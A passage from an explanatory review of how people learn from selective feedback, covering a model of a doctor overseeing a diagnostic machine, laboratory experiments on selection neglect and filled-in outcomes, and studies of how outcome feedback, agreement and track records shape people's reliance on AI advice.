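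The closest the abstract comes to a justification is that the stakes are high, so the doctor "primarily focuses on making the best choice for the task at hand". This explains why she never performs a biopsy just to check the machine, but it explains less well why she ignores readings she already has. The article cites Schwartzstein on selective attention and Camacho, Donkers and Stremersch on how salient cases affect what physicians learn about drugs. These citations suggest a psychological reason, that a biopsy result holds a doctor's attention and a patient she sent home does not. This is plausible, but the theorems assume that doctors learn this way, and experiments would be needed to test it.

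Counting alarms also requires knowledge that a real doctor may lack. Suppose she follows the machine and isn't sure of the prevalence. A better machine at 70% prevalence correctly flags 63% of all patients and wrongly flags 3%. A worse machine at 90% prevalence produces the same two figures. She can't distinguish these situations from the number of alarms or the biopsy results, however many patients she sees. She could distinguish them using her own readings, because the patients she reads as positive but the machine doesn't flag would make up 11% of all patients in the first situation and 23% in the second. But this works only if she knows her own accuracy, which she may have learned from an equally selective set of outcomes.

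Wrong assumptions of this kind can do harm even when a doctor updates correctly. *2-Step Agent* (2026) models a user who uses Bayesian methods to update on an AI's prediction and then decides what to do. In its simulations, a single misaligned prior belief was enough to make outcomes worse than without the AI.

At the other extreme, the user in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check an AI assistant's claims, starts from the error rate she has been told and learns after every claim whether the assistant was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan confirm in their appendix that their doctor, too, would always learn the truth about the machine with such feedback. A hospital could provide this feedback only by testing every patient.

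A simpler step is to record the readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises radiologists to note every case where they overrule the model or it overrules them. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, such a log would preserve part of the evidence that the doctor ignores. She would also need to record the cases where both readings were negative, since these are the strongest evidence for a better machine.

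### If the machine reports a confidence score

The machine in the model outputs only yes or no. Suppose it also reports the probability that the patient is ill with each alarm. At 30% prevalence, 79% of the patients flagged by a better machine are ill (270 of 340), compared with 50% for a worse one (210 of 420). If the machine reports 79%, the doctor can check whether about 79% of the flagged patients turn out to be ill.

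This check avoids the mistake that prevalence causes, because it doesn't depend on the number of alarms. She now multiplies her odds in favor of the better machine by 0.79/0.50, or 1.59, after a correct alarm and by 0.21/0.50, or 0.41, after a false one. If she performs a biopsy on every flagged patient, her log-odds rise by about 63 per 1,000 patients when the machine is better, whereas before they fell by 9. When the machine is worse, they fall by about 89. Selection that depends only on the machine's output leaves observed calibration unchanged, as it does for loans approved by score alone.

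The difficulty returns in another form when the doctor can overrule the machine. While she requires both readings to be positive, she performs biopsies only on the flagged patients she also judges to be ill. If the machine is worse, 168 of these 210 patients are ill, or 80%. A worse machine that reports 79% on every alarm would therefore look almost perfectly calibrated, though only half of all the patients it flags are ill. Her own judgment hides the machine's overconfidence, just as the loan officer's interviews did. A better machine that reports 79% would look too cautious, because 94% of the patients she tests would be ill. To tell the two apart, she has to compare the results with the rate she should expect when both readings are positive, which is 94% for a better machine and 80% for a worse one.

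If the scores varied from patient to patient, the doctor's decision would depend on both the score and her trust in the machine. If she had little trust in it, she might still act on a score of 99% but ignore one of 60%. She would then learn whether its highest scores are accurate but hardly anything about its low ones, which she relies on when she sends patients home.

All this assumes the score is meant as a probability. AuntMinnieEurope warns radiologists that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of malignancy. If the score only ranks patients, the doctor would first have to work out what share of patients with each score are ill, but she has outcomes only for those she chose to test.

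## Laboratory selection tasks: how people treat outcomes they never saw

De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who learns nothing from a patient she doesn't test, and Einhorn and Hogarth model a judge who gains confidence from the people she hired. Both models make assumptions about how people treat outcomes they never see. Psychologists and economists have tested such assumptions in laboratory tasks, where the experimenter knows even the outcomes hidden from participants.

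One account is that people tally only the outcomes they see, so their beliefs reflect how those cases were selected. Economists call this selection neglect, because people treat a selected sample as if it represented all cases. The other account is that people also remember the cases without outcomes, and store each one with the outcome they expected. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) call this constructivist coding, because people construct part of the experience they encode in memory.

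A hypothetical employer has 200 applicants. One hundred have good references, and 80 of them would succeed. The other 100 have poor references, and 20 of them would succeed. She expects people with poor references to fail, so she hires only the 100 with good ones.

If she tallies only the outcomes she sees, she remembers 80 successes in 100 cases and concludes that 80% of applicants can do the job. If she also fills in the 100 missing outcomes as failures, she remembers 80 successes in 200 cases and concludes that 40% can. The true figure is 50%, so the first estimate is too high and the second is too low.

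She makes the same good hiring decisions on both accounts, but the accounts differ when a candidate's references are missing. If hiring is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 60%, the employer who tallies will hire this candidate and the employer who fills in will not. An experimenter therefore has to distinguish the two by asking about beliefs or finding cases where the beliefs lead to different decisions.

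### Learning from one's own selections

Elwin and colleagues noted that nearly all cognitive models of learning and judgment assume complete and representative feedback. They tested people in a simple decision task and found that selective feedback did not impair performance. They concluded that what participants had learned was "not a mere recording of the observed outcomes", and that participants had reconstructed part of their experience from their general knowledge of the task.

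The first finding counts against the idea that selective feedback ruins people's decisions. The second is the evidence that people fill in missing outcomes. The first doesn't show this by itself, because the employer above would also have chosen well by tallying.

Most such experiments use a base rate of one half, but few hiring or screening tasks have that base rate. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, therefore used base rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. Participants judged each case from several cues and decided whether to act on it. With full feedback, they learned the outcome of every case. With conditional feedback, they learned the outcome only if they had acted, as an employer learns only how the people it hires perform.

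Participants with full feedback performed best, but their advantage was small after 300 learning trials. The kind of feedback had a clearer effect on how often people acted. At base rates of 50% and 80%, participants with conditional feedback acted systematically less often than those with full feedback. At 20%, they eventually acted about as often, but took longer to reach that rate.

Filling in would produce this pattern. A person who stores her rejected cases as failures is nearly always right when only 20% of cases would succeed. When 80% would succeed, she has stored many would-be successes as failures, so her memory makes the next borderline case look worse than it is. Stewart and colleagues regard their results as partial support for constructivist coding. Their simulations also suggested that people may be overconfident when they get no feedback, which would mean they are too sure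 that the cases they turned down were bad.

But people could become too strict without filling in the outcomes they never saw. Suppose cases are worth accepting if they score above 50. One participant starts with a cutoff of 40, sees many failures between 40 and 50, and raises it. Another starts with a cutoff of 60 and never sees an outcome between 50 and 60, so she has no evidence that she should lower it. The average cutoff across both kinds of participant ends up too high, even if neither remembers any rejected cases. How often people act is therefore weak evidence about what they store in memory.

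### How an expected failure becomes a remembered one

The 2010 paper *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* tackled the question of storage more directly, in three experiments. The researchers used the generalized context model, developed by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, in which people judge a new case by its resemblance to the cases they remember. In its basic form,

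P(success) = similarity to remembered successes / similarity to all remembered cases,

where each similarity is a sum over the remembered cases.

The model's predictions depend on what people store when they get no feedback. Suppose an employer hired ten applicants, six of whom succeeded, and rejected ten others, and a new applicant resembles all twenty equally. The new applicant's predicted chance of success is 6/10, or 60%, if she stored nothing about the people she rejected, but 6/20, or 30%, if she stored them as failures. Researchers can infer what people stored by checking which version of the model better fits those people's judgments.

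In some conditions, participants, like the employer, saw an outcome only if they had made a certain decision. In others, whether they saw the outcome depended on what it was. The results supported a specific form of constructivist coding, in which people store a case without feedback as having had whichever outcome they think most likely.

This means they round. If an employer thinks 40% of the applicants she rejects would have succeeded, but stores only the most likely outcome for each, she should remember them all as failures. This pushes her estimate towards zero, although she has learned nothing new. Storing each applicant as "40% likely to succeed" would have kept it at 40%.

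Filling in unseen outcomes with expected ones preserves good decisions when the expectations are accurate, but causes problems when they are false. If people with poor references usually fail, storing them as failures keeps the employer's memory roughly accurate and stops her from concluding that nearly everyone succeeds.

Suppose that 60% of the applicants from a certain college would do well. The employer hires five of them and four fail, which has a chance of about 8%. She now estimates their success rate at 20% and rejects the next 95 applicants from the college, 57 of whom would have done well. If she remembers all 95 as failures, she becomes more certain with each rejection that she is right to reject, and her estimate falls to 1%, or one success in 100 cases.

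An employer who only tallies would have started with the same false belief, and she would also have stopped hiring from the college. But her estimate would have stayed at 20%, based on five people. If a labour shortage then forces both employers to hire another five people from the college, and three succeed, the employer who tallies will have seen four successes in ten and raise her estimate to 40%. The employer who fills in will remember four successes in 105 cases, or about 4%, so the same experience does much less to correct her belief.

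The experiments support the rule for how people store cases. That rule implies that the false belief will persist, but only if people also give an outcome they inferred the same weight as one they saw. Someone who remembers that she never found out how the 95 applicants did could give those inferred outcomes less weight.

### Projects that other people chose to fund

People often learn from records of what others chose to do. A person thinking of starting a business can look at existing businesses, but not at results from ideas that nobody funded. The economist Philippe Jehiel used this in a 2018 model to explain why entrepreneurs are often too optimistic. Investors in the model look up how projects like theirs have done, but overlook that earlier investors had reasons for choosing those projects. They can therefore become too optimistic without being vain or prone to wishful thinking.

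Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, turned the model into a laboratory game. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22, and the investor saw only one of the dice. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a successful project paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 1/3.40, or about 29%.

An investor who knows these rules can work out her chances. If her die shows s, the other two must add up to at least 22 − s, which has a probability of (s² − s)/200. This is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9, so she should invest only if she sees a 9 or a 10.

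Participants played in groups of three, and each member saw a different die. They also had a chart of projects that the other two members had invested in. For each value of the participant's own die, the chart showed the number of these projects and the share that had succeeded. Participants never learned what happened to projects that nobody invested in.

The chart is too favourable because the others invested when *their* dice were high, and their dice count towards the total. In Jehiel's model, a naive extrapolator is an investor who treats the success rates in the chart as accurate. If everyone in the group does this, the model predicts that each of them will invest whenever they see a 6 or more. The rules of the game then imply the following success rates.

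| Investor's die | True chance of success | Success rate in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% |
| 7 | 21% | 40% |
| 8 | 28% | 50% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 70% |

The 30% for a 6 is just above the break-even point and the 20% for a 5 is below it, so the investors have no reason to change what they do. But a sound investor would earn an average of 7.5 cents per project considered, while a naive one would lose 0.7 cents.

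The chart is more misleading when the other members choose better. If the other two members were sound investors who waited for a 9 or a 10, the chart would show a 35% success rate for a 5. A naive extrapolator would then invest at 5, where the true chance of success is 10%.

Barron and colleagues ran the game in Berlin with 192 participants, 48 in each of four versions. Participants knew how the dice determined success, so in principle they didn't need the chart. In each of 20 rounds, they stated whether they would invest at each value from 1 to 10, and the computer applied this plan to 50 new projects.

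| Version | What the chart covers | Share of die values at which a naive extrapolator invests | Share at which a sound investor invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Projects the other two members invested in | 50% | 20% |
| Control | All projects the other two members considered | 20% | 20% |
| Same die | As in "Selected", but all members see the same die | 20% | 20% |
| Robot | As in "Selected", but one member is a computer that sees all three dice and invests only in successes | 58% | 20% |

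These shares are predictions, and participants' behaviour differed between versions as naive extrapolation predicts. They invested too readily when they learned from selected projects, and more so when one of the other members was the computer, which they knew invested only in successes. The bias disappeared when all members saw the same die.

When everyone decides on the same die, the group is like a lender that approves loans by score alone. The chart may have gaps, but the success rates in it are correct.

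Participants may have relied on the chart because the probabilities were hard to work out, or they may have enjoyed taking risks. In a second experiment, conducted online, Barron and colleagues separated beliefs from attitudes to risk by giving each participant three nearly identical choices. One was an investment with a record of other people's results. The other two were lotteries with stated probabilities, one using the investment's true probabilities and the other using those a naive reader would infer from the record.

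Someone who treats the investment like the second lottery has presumably taken the record at face value. The average participant tended toward this, and the overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. When the researchers simplified the process behind the record, participants were less naive, but substantial naivety remained.

### Whether missing numbers come to mind

People who misread a selected record may not think of the missing cases, or may think of them but not know how to correct for them. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed experiments at the University of Bonn to find out which.

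Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each of which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

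In one task, participants saw four of six numbers: 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. A participant who had guessed "above 100" could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, because otherwise the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate of the overall average was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and their average estimate was 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers gave an average estimate of 119.4.

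Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0 (the best estimate) to 1 (the plain average of the visible numbers). The group with missing numbers averaged 0.49 over eight tasks. Participants were paid for accuracy, and this group's expected earnings from the tasks were €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

The average was near one half, but few participants consistently corrected for half of the problem. In this and two similar versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were closest to one of the extremes, correcting either fully or not at all. Individual answers were noisy, and only 53% of participants followed a recognizable rule in at least three tasks. Of those, 87% were at one of the extremes.

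Participants could also have reached halfway estimates by filling in the missing numbers. In the task above, a participant who assumed that each missing number was 100, the average of all the numbers the computer could draw, would have estimated (520 + 200)/6, or 120, which is almost exactly participants' average answer.

Enke tested this possibility by removing the selection. Another 75 participants estimated the average of eight numbers after seeing four of them, now chosen at random. If the four visible numbers average 120, the best estimate is 110, because the expected average of the other four is 100. Participants could get this right by filling in 100 for each missing number. Yet many again gave the average of the numbers they saw, and the distribution of neglect was statistically indistinguishable from that in the original version. These participants apparently did not fill in the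 missing numbers at all.

Averaging a random sample is usually sensible. A bank can estimate the repayment rate among a million people from the average of a random thousand. Averaging is a mistake in Enke's task only because the missing numbers make up half of the quantity that participants have to estimate. The experiment shows that many people overlook missing numbers even when there is no selection to understand, but it does not show that random samples normally mislead them.

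Most participants could have made the correction if they had thought of it. When Enke told them that ten numbers were all above 100, or all below it, and asked for the average, almost 80% answered correctly. He then gave 72 new participants a hint, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention also to the numbers they were not shown. Their median neglect was 0.10, compared with 0.50 among 75 participants who did the task without the hint. Mean neglect fell less, from 0.50 to 0.30, so some people still failed to correct for the missing numbers even with the hint.

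People were also more likely to think of the missing numbers when the visible ones were easy to average. In three further versions, with 75 participants each, any missing number had to be 70 if the participant had guessed "above 100". Participants might see 130, 130, 130 and 130 in the simple version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one. Correcting for the missing numbers is equally easy in both, but the complex version requires more arithmetic, and it increased neglect by about 0.3. Neglect was also higher in the complex version than in a version where participants averaged only two numbers. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy calculating have less attention left for the missing numbers.

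Enke had 75 participants do six extra tasks first and told them the true average after each, along with what they would have earned. They still neglected the missing numbers as much as people without this practice. Participants could see from the feedback how large their errors were, but not that the errors came from numbers they hadn't seen. In an earlier set of experiments, participants could revise their estimates after seeing two other people's, but most kept their original answer.

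### A vote that decides what gets tried

Enke's participants knew the selection rule. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté in common value environments*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) did not tell participants the rule, and gave them 100 rounds to learn it. In each round, a participant and two computers voted for either a risky project or a safe one. The risky project paid 5 points if it was good and 1 if it was bad, and the safe project paid a known amount in between. Participants learned whether the risky project was good only if it won the vote.

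In one version, the computers voted at random. In the other, both voted for the risky project whenever it was good, and each voted for it a third of the time when it was bad. In this second version, a participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, and they disagreed only if the project was bad. Participants should therefore always have voted for the safe project.

The outcomes she saw suggested otherwise. If half of the risky projects were good, for example, a participant who always voted for them would have found that 64% of those that won were good. But whenever her own vote for the risky project decided the result, the project was bad. She could have noticed this, because the history on her screen included the computers' votes.

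Most participants learned to vote correctly when the computers voted at random, but almost none did when the computers' votes carried information. In that case, the beliefs they reported at the end mostly failed to account for the selection, though participants adjusted for it somewhat. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the median participant gave rounds in which her vote had been decisive about three times as much weight as other rounds. Decisive rounds made up only about a third of the total, so the extra weight had little effect on her choices.

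### Why the results differ

Selective feedback did little harm to decisions in the first two experiments but misled people in the other three. Several differences between the tasks could explain this.

| Experiment | Who selects | Does the participant know how? | Cases without outcomes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elwin and colleagues | The participant | Yes, by her own decisions | Visible | Decisions and what people learned | No loss of performance |
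| Stewart and colleagues | The participant | Yes, by her own decisions | Visible | Decisions | Small loss, too few positive decisions at higher base rates |
| Barron and colleagues | Other investors | Only in part | Absent | Investment choices | Too many investments |
| Enke | A computer, based on the participant's first guess | Yes, exactly | Absent, but participants can count them | Stated estimates | About half of full neglect on average |
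| Esponda and Vespa | A majority of the participant and two computers | No | Listed in the history | Votes and stated beliefs | Almost nobody learned |

The person who makes the selection has looked at every case. An employer who rejects an applicant has read the file and formed an expectation, which she can store in place of the outcome she never sees. Someone who reads a chart of funded projects has no such expectations about the unfunded ones, because she never saw them. This would explain why the evidence for filling in comes from tasks in which people judged each case themselves, while the evidence for neglect is strongest where someone or something else made the selection.

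Seeing the cases isn't enough, though. Esponda and Vespa's participants had voted in every round, and the history also listed the rounds without an outcome. The difficulty was understanding what the other votes revealed about the project, which participants would have had to work out for themselves. Knowing the rule isn't enough either, since many of Enke's participants ignored it even after passing a test on it.

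How much error a study finds also depends on whether it measures decisions or beliefs. A decision only has to be on the right side of a cutoff, so it can be right even if the belief behind it is badly wrong. In the dice game, a naive extrapolator who sees a 9 believes that her chance of success is 60%. The true chance is 36%, but she should invest in either case. Her mistake affects her choices only when she sees a 6, a 7 or an 8. Testing her choices only on 9s and 10s would show no loss of performance, but asking for her estimates would reveal large errors. Enke's task exposes every error because participants have to state a number.

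This may partly explain why Elwin and colleagues found no impairment. Their participants could have made good decisions even with mistaken beliefs about the overall success rate. But the measure can't be the whole explanation, because Barron and colleagues found errors in choices, and so did Esponda and Vespa.

None of these experiments varied all of these features while holding the rest constant, so the explanation rests on comparing tasks that also differ in other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same cases and visible outcomes, but let one group make the selections and show the other only the resulting record. If the explanation is right, people who made the selections should underestimate the overall success rate, and people who read the record should overestimate it.

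### Reading an AI's track record

None of these experiments involved an AI's track record, so applying their results to one is an inference. A screen might show a new loan officer how applicants with a score of 90% have turned out. In the earlier loan example, it would show a repayment rate of 90%, although the true rate was 72%. The officer did not conduct the interviews and has not seen the refused applicants' files.

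She is in a similar position to the participants who learned from other people's investments. If she reacts as most of them did, she will assume that anyone with that score has a 90% chance of repaying. The dice game suggests that her mistake will be larger if the previous officers were good at their job. A note explaining that the figure covers only approved loans may not prevent this mistake, since Enke's participants understood the selection rule and many still averaged what they saw.

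The lender could show the number of refused applicants next to the repayment rate. Enke's hint suggests that this would remind some officers of the missing outcomes, and his results on complexity suggest keeping the rest of the screen simple. But his participants could work out that each missing number was 70 on average, while the officer can't work out from the lender's own records how often refused applicants would have repaid.

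Someone who has used the AI herself for years is in a different position, because she has seen the cases she turned down, but not their outcomes. The employer's unskilled AI recommended 200 of 1,000 applicants, and 160 of those 200 succeeded. If she counts only the outcomes she saw, the AI was right 80% of the time. If she trusted its predictions of failure and remembers the other 800 applicants as failures, she will think it was right in 960 of 1,000 cases, or 96%, when it was actually right in 32%.

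Filling in unseen outcomes could also make an AI seem less reliable. An employer who distrusts the AI and rejects an applicant it recommended will expect that the applicant would have failed. If she remembers this expected failure as a real one, she will count it as a mistake by the AI, although she never found out how the applicant would have done. Two employers who began with opposite opinions of the same AI could each end up remembering years of evidence for their own view.

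So a list of refused applicants would remind users that outcomes are missing, but it might also encourage them to fill in the outcomes they expect. Marking each missing outcome as "unknown" might discourage this, though none of these experiments tested it.

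## Experiments with AI advice: what people learn with full, limited or no feedback

In most experiments on AI advice, participants never learn how any case turned out, and in most of the others they learn how every case did. A loan officer, by contrast, learns whether her borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants she refused would have. The experiments still show how seeing outcomes changes people's reliance on an AI, and how people judge an adviser when they see no outcomes.

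### Feedback on every case or on none

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which researchers call negative synergy. For example, if a person alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI in 80%, and the person with the AI's help in 77%, the AI has helped her, but the synergy is negative because she would have done better if she had always followed the AI.

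Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that participants in the 74 studies in the meta-analysis had little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Two coders read each study and recorded, for every experimental condition, whether participants got feedback on outcomes and how often. Only 10 studies had conditions with feedback, and those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 results. Feedback came after every case for 94 of these results and after every 30 cases for the other four. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without feedback.

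The table gives the estimated synergy in standard deviations of performance, with 95% intervals for the differences. These differences are separate estimates, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the columns.

| Conditions | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |
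| AI gave no explanation | −0.14 | −0.02 | No clear difference |

The analysis started with a 50% probability that feedback was related to synergy. The data raised this to 70% across all conditions and to 96% where the AI explained its advice, but lowered it to 37% where the AI gave no explanation. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use outcomes to learn whether the AI is reliable.

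Berger and colleagues first posted the reanalysis in December 2025, then retitled it and softened its claims. In the August 2026 version, they call the overall evidence for feedback "tentative" and say that experiments would be needed to establish cause. None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback, so they had to compare results across studies that used different tasks and AIs. Researchers may be more likely to give feedback in tasks where people have something to add to the AI's advice. Adjusting for other recorded features of the studies did not change the direction of the estimates, but Berger and colleagues could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The finding for feedback combined with explanations is based on only 24 results, from at most five publications.

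Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, had already tested for causal effects by randomly assigning 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to get feedback or not, and to get one of two kinds of explanation or none. Participants estimated the chance that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own. Those with feedback learned after each case what the couple had decided.

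The researchers measured reliance by how far a participant's answer moved toward the AI's prediction, as a share of the initial gap between them. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 80% and changes her answer to 60% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Feedback raised reliance by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.10 to 0.44 in the second. Explanations had smaller and less reliable effects, and feedback worked about equally well with and without them.

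These figures measure how far people moved towards the AI, while the reanalysis measured performance, where feedback mattered mainly in combination with explanations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can rely on an AI more without making much better predictions. Ahn and colleagues also found that feedback had only a modest effect on accuracy.

The AI in this experiment was more accurate than the average participant, so relying on it more usually made sense. The experiment does not show whether feedback would have reduced reliance on an AI that people should have relied on less. Participants also saw only a dozen cases, two of them for practice, which is too few to check whether a stated probability is accurate. If an AI gives each of ten cases a 70% chance when the true rate is 50%, the predicted outcome will still occur in seven or more of them about 17% of the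 time.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 272 people, came closer to testing an overconfident score. After ten practice cases, participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the AI's mistakes, the researchers picked cases in which its confidence was misleadingly high.

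Some participants saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how accurate it had been for similar people. Both kinds of information helped them tell when to follow the AI, and the record on similar people helped slightly more. But everyone learned after each decision whether it had been correct, so they could discover an overconfident mistake by the AI whatever they had answered.

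### Judging an adviser by whether it agrees

People who never see outcomes may learn very little about an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI gave participants recommendations such as "Over 21" or "Under 21", but they weren't told how it worked. They got no explicit feedback and, as a group, showed no sign of learning during the experiment. The paper proposes giving future participants feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, or on both the AI and their own first judgment.

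But people do have their own answers to compare with an adviser's, and under some conditions the comparison is informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right a share h of the time and her adviser a share a of the time, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = h·a + (1 − h)·(1 − a) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)·a.

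If h, the share of cases she gets right, is above one half, a more accurate adviser agrees with her more often. If she is right 71% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her 63% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees with her 54% of the time. If she is only guessing, h is one half and every adviser agrees with her half of the time, so she can't learn how accurate an adviser is from how often they agree.

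*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) used nine experiments to test whether people choose advisers this way, analysing data from 360 people. The advisers were computer programs, but the research was about advice in general, not AI. Participants answered questions with the help of each of two advisers in turn, then chose which one to consult on later questions. In one task they judged which of two boxes contained more dots, and in the other they judged whether a historical event happened before or after a given year. The table shows how often participants chose the first adviser in each pair, where 50% means no preference.

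| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |

Neither the 45% nor the 52% differs significantly from no preference. So without feedback, people could pick out the more accurate adviser in the dots task but not in the dates task. Based on the formula, this may be because agreement was a much weaker guide in the dates task, where participants answered only 59% of questions correctly, compared with 71% in the dots task. They also had only 15 dates questions with each adviser, but 60 dots questions. On those 15 questions, the accurate adviser would have agreed with them about 8.3 times on average and the inaccurate one about 7.7 times.

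Without feedback, participants preferred the adviser that agreed with them more often, even though it was no more accurate than the other. With feedback, they showed no detectable preference, though the drop from 63% to 52% could be due to chance. In the remaining experiments, participants chose between an accurate adviser and one that tended to agree with them. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, but without it their preferences varied widely.

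The formula fails when adviser and participant make the same mistakes. In the dots task, Jaquiery and Yeung built two advisers that were both right 71% of the time. One agreed with participants on 84% of the questions they got right and 61% of those they got wrong. The other agreed on 66% and 17%, respectively. Overall, the first agreed with participants 77% of the time and the second 52%. Applying the formula to these overall rates gives an accuracy of 115% for the first adviser and 54% for the second.

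If an adviser's mistakes are independent of a participant's, the adviser cannot agree with her more often than she is right, because even a perfect adviser would disagree with each of her mistakes. So if she is right 71% of the time and an adviser agrees with her 77% of the time, they must share some errors. She can draw this conclusion only if she knows her own accuracy, which is hard to learn without seeing outcomes.

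The less agreeable adviser was more useful. It gave the right answer to 83% of the questions participants got wrong, compared with 39% for the more agreeable adviser. Participants who preferred the agreeable adviser were therefore choosing the one that corrected less than half as many of their mistakes.

An AI that has learned from the decisions of the people it advises is likely to share their errors. Suppose a lender trains an AI to predict which applications its officers will refuse. If the officers wrongly refuse people with irregular incomes, the AI will recommend the same refusals, and the officers may take its agreement as confirmation that they were right.

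A loan officer who sees only the outcomes of her own loans may judge the AI's advice by two standards. She can check its advice to lend against whether borrowers repay, but she can compare its advice to refuse only with her own opinion. If she assumes that the applicants she refused would have defaulted, as the experiments on constructivist coding suggest people do, an AI that copied her refusals would seem never to be wrong about them. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants had feedback on every question or on none, so their experiments do not show whether people combine the two standards in this way.

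### Learning from a record of past results

A new user may see a summary of an AI's past results before using it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) studied how people react to such records in a preregistered online experiment (they published their hypotheses and methods in advance). They recruited 900 people and, as planned, excluded the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, leaving 810.

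Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to "count on" the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but the researchers told one group that the results came from an AI's stock-market predictions, another that they came from a person's, and a third that they came from dice rolls. Half the sequences had five or six successes, and the other half had two or three.

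Herold and colleagues measured how strongly people reacted to the record by how much more often a participant counted on another success after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The average difference was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human forecaster and 30 for the dice. According to their regression model, people counted on the AI a little over 20% of the time after a poor record and about 80% of the time after a good one.

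People reacted significantly less to an AI's record than to a person's in the regression, which used every decision, but not in the preregistered test, which compared each participant's average reaction. In both tests, people reacted much more strongly to either forecaster than to dice.

People who thought they were watching dice were about 14 points less likely to expect another success when the successes came late in a sequence instead of early. The order made almost no difference to this expectation when people thought they were watching an AI or a human forecaster.

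In a second stage, participants learned how many of their 24 decisions had been correct and chose between an AI and a human forecaster for one more round. The researchers had arranged the ninth results so that the most common answers were mostly right for half of the participants and mostly wrong for the others. Of those who had watched the AI, 65% chose it again after good results and 47% after poor ones. Of those who had watched a person, 25% stayed with a human forecaster after good results and 12% after poor ones. The effect of feedback did not differ significantly between those who had watched the AI and those who had watched a person. The feedback was about the participants' own performance, so it was only indirect evidence about the forecaster.

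The experiment did not assess whether people reacted too strongly or too weakly to the eight results. The right reaction depends on how much forecasters differ in skill, and eight results are weak evidence if most forecasters do about as well as guessing. But the experiment does show that a short record can greatly change people's willingness to rely on an AI. The sequences included all eight results, unlike a lender's record, which covers only approved loans.

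### When the decision determines what people see

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses mathematically how fast someone can learn to use an AI's confidence score. The decision-maker has her own confidence level before she sees the score. With four levels of her own and 13 possible scores, she has to learn the best decision for each of 52 combinations.

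The task is easier if the outcome becomes more likely whenever either her confidence or the AI's score goes up, which the paper calls alignment. She then needs only one cutoff on the AI's score for each level of her confidence, or four in all. With H confidence levels, B possible scores and T cases, the total loss from decisions made while learning can grow at least in proportion to √(H·B·T) without alignment, whatever method she uses. With alignment, a simple method keeps this loss to the order of √(H·T·log T), which doesn't depend on the number of scores.

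The researchers tested this on data from two earlier studies, in which 703 people played a card game with an AI's help and 471 people did four classification tasks. The learners were algorithms, which used the participants' recorded confidence. In every card-game group and three of the four classification tasks, the method with cutoffs lost less than one that learned each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect.

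All of this assumes that the decision-maker sees every outcome. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics before a laboratory has tested the infection for resistance. She gets the test result whatever she prescribed, so she can work out how any other cutoff would have performed. A lender that approves loans by a score cutoff can do this only for stricter cutoffs, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

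The paper names loans and medical treatment as decisions of this kind and leaves them to future work. The experiments with people described above don't cover them either, because what participants saw never depended on whether they had followed the AI. These experiments therefore can't show whether someone who screens an AI's recommendations notices that her own screening makes the AI's score look better. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's model of a supervising doctor, what the doctor sees does depend on whether she follows the AI, but how she learns from it is an assumption of the model.

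### Testing an overconfident score

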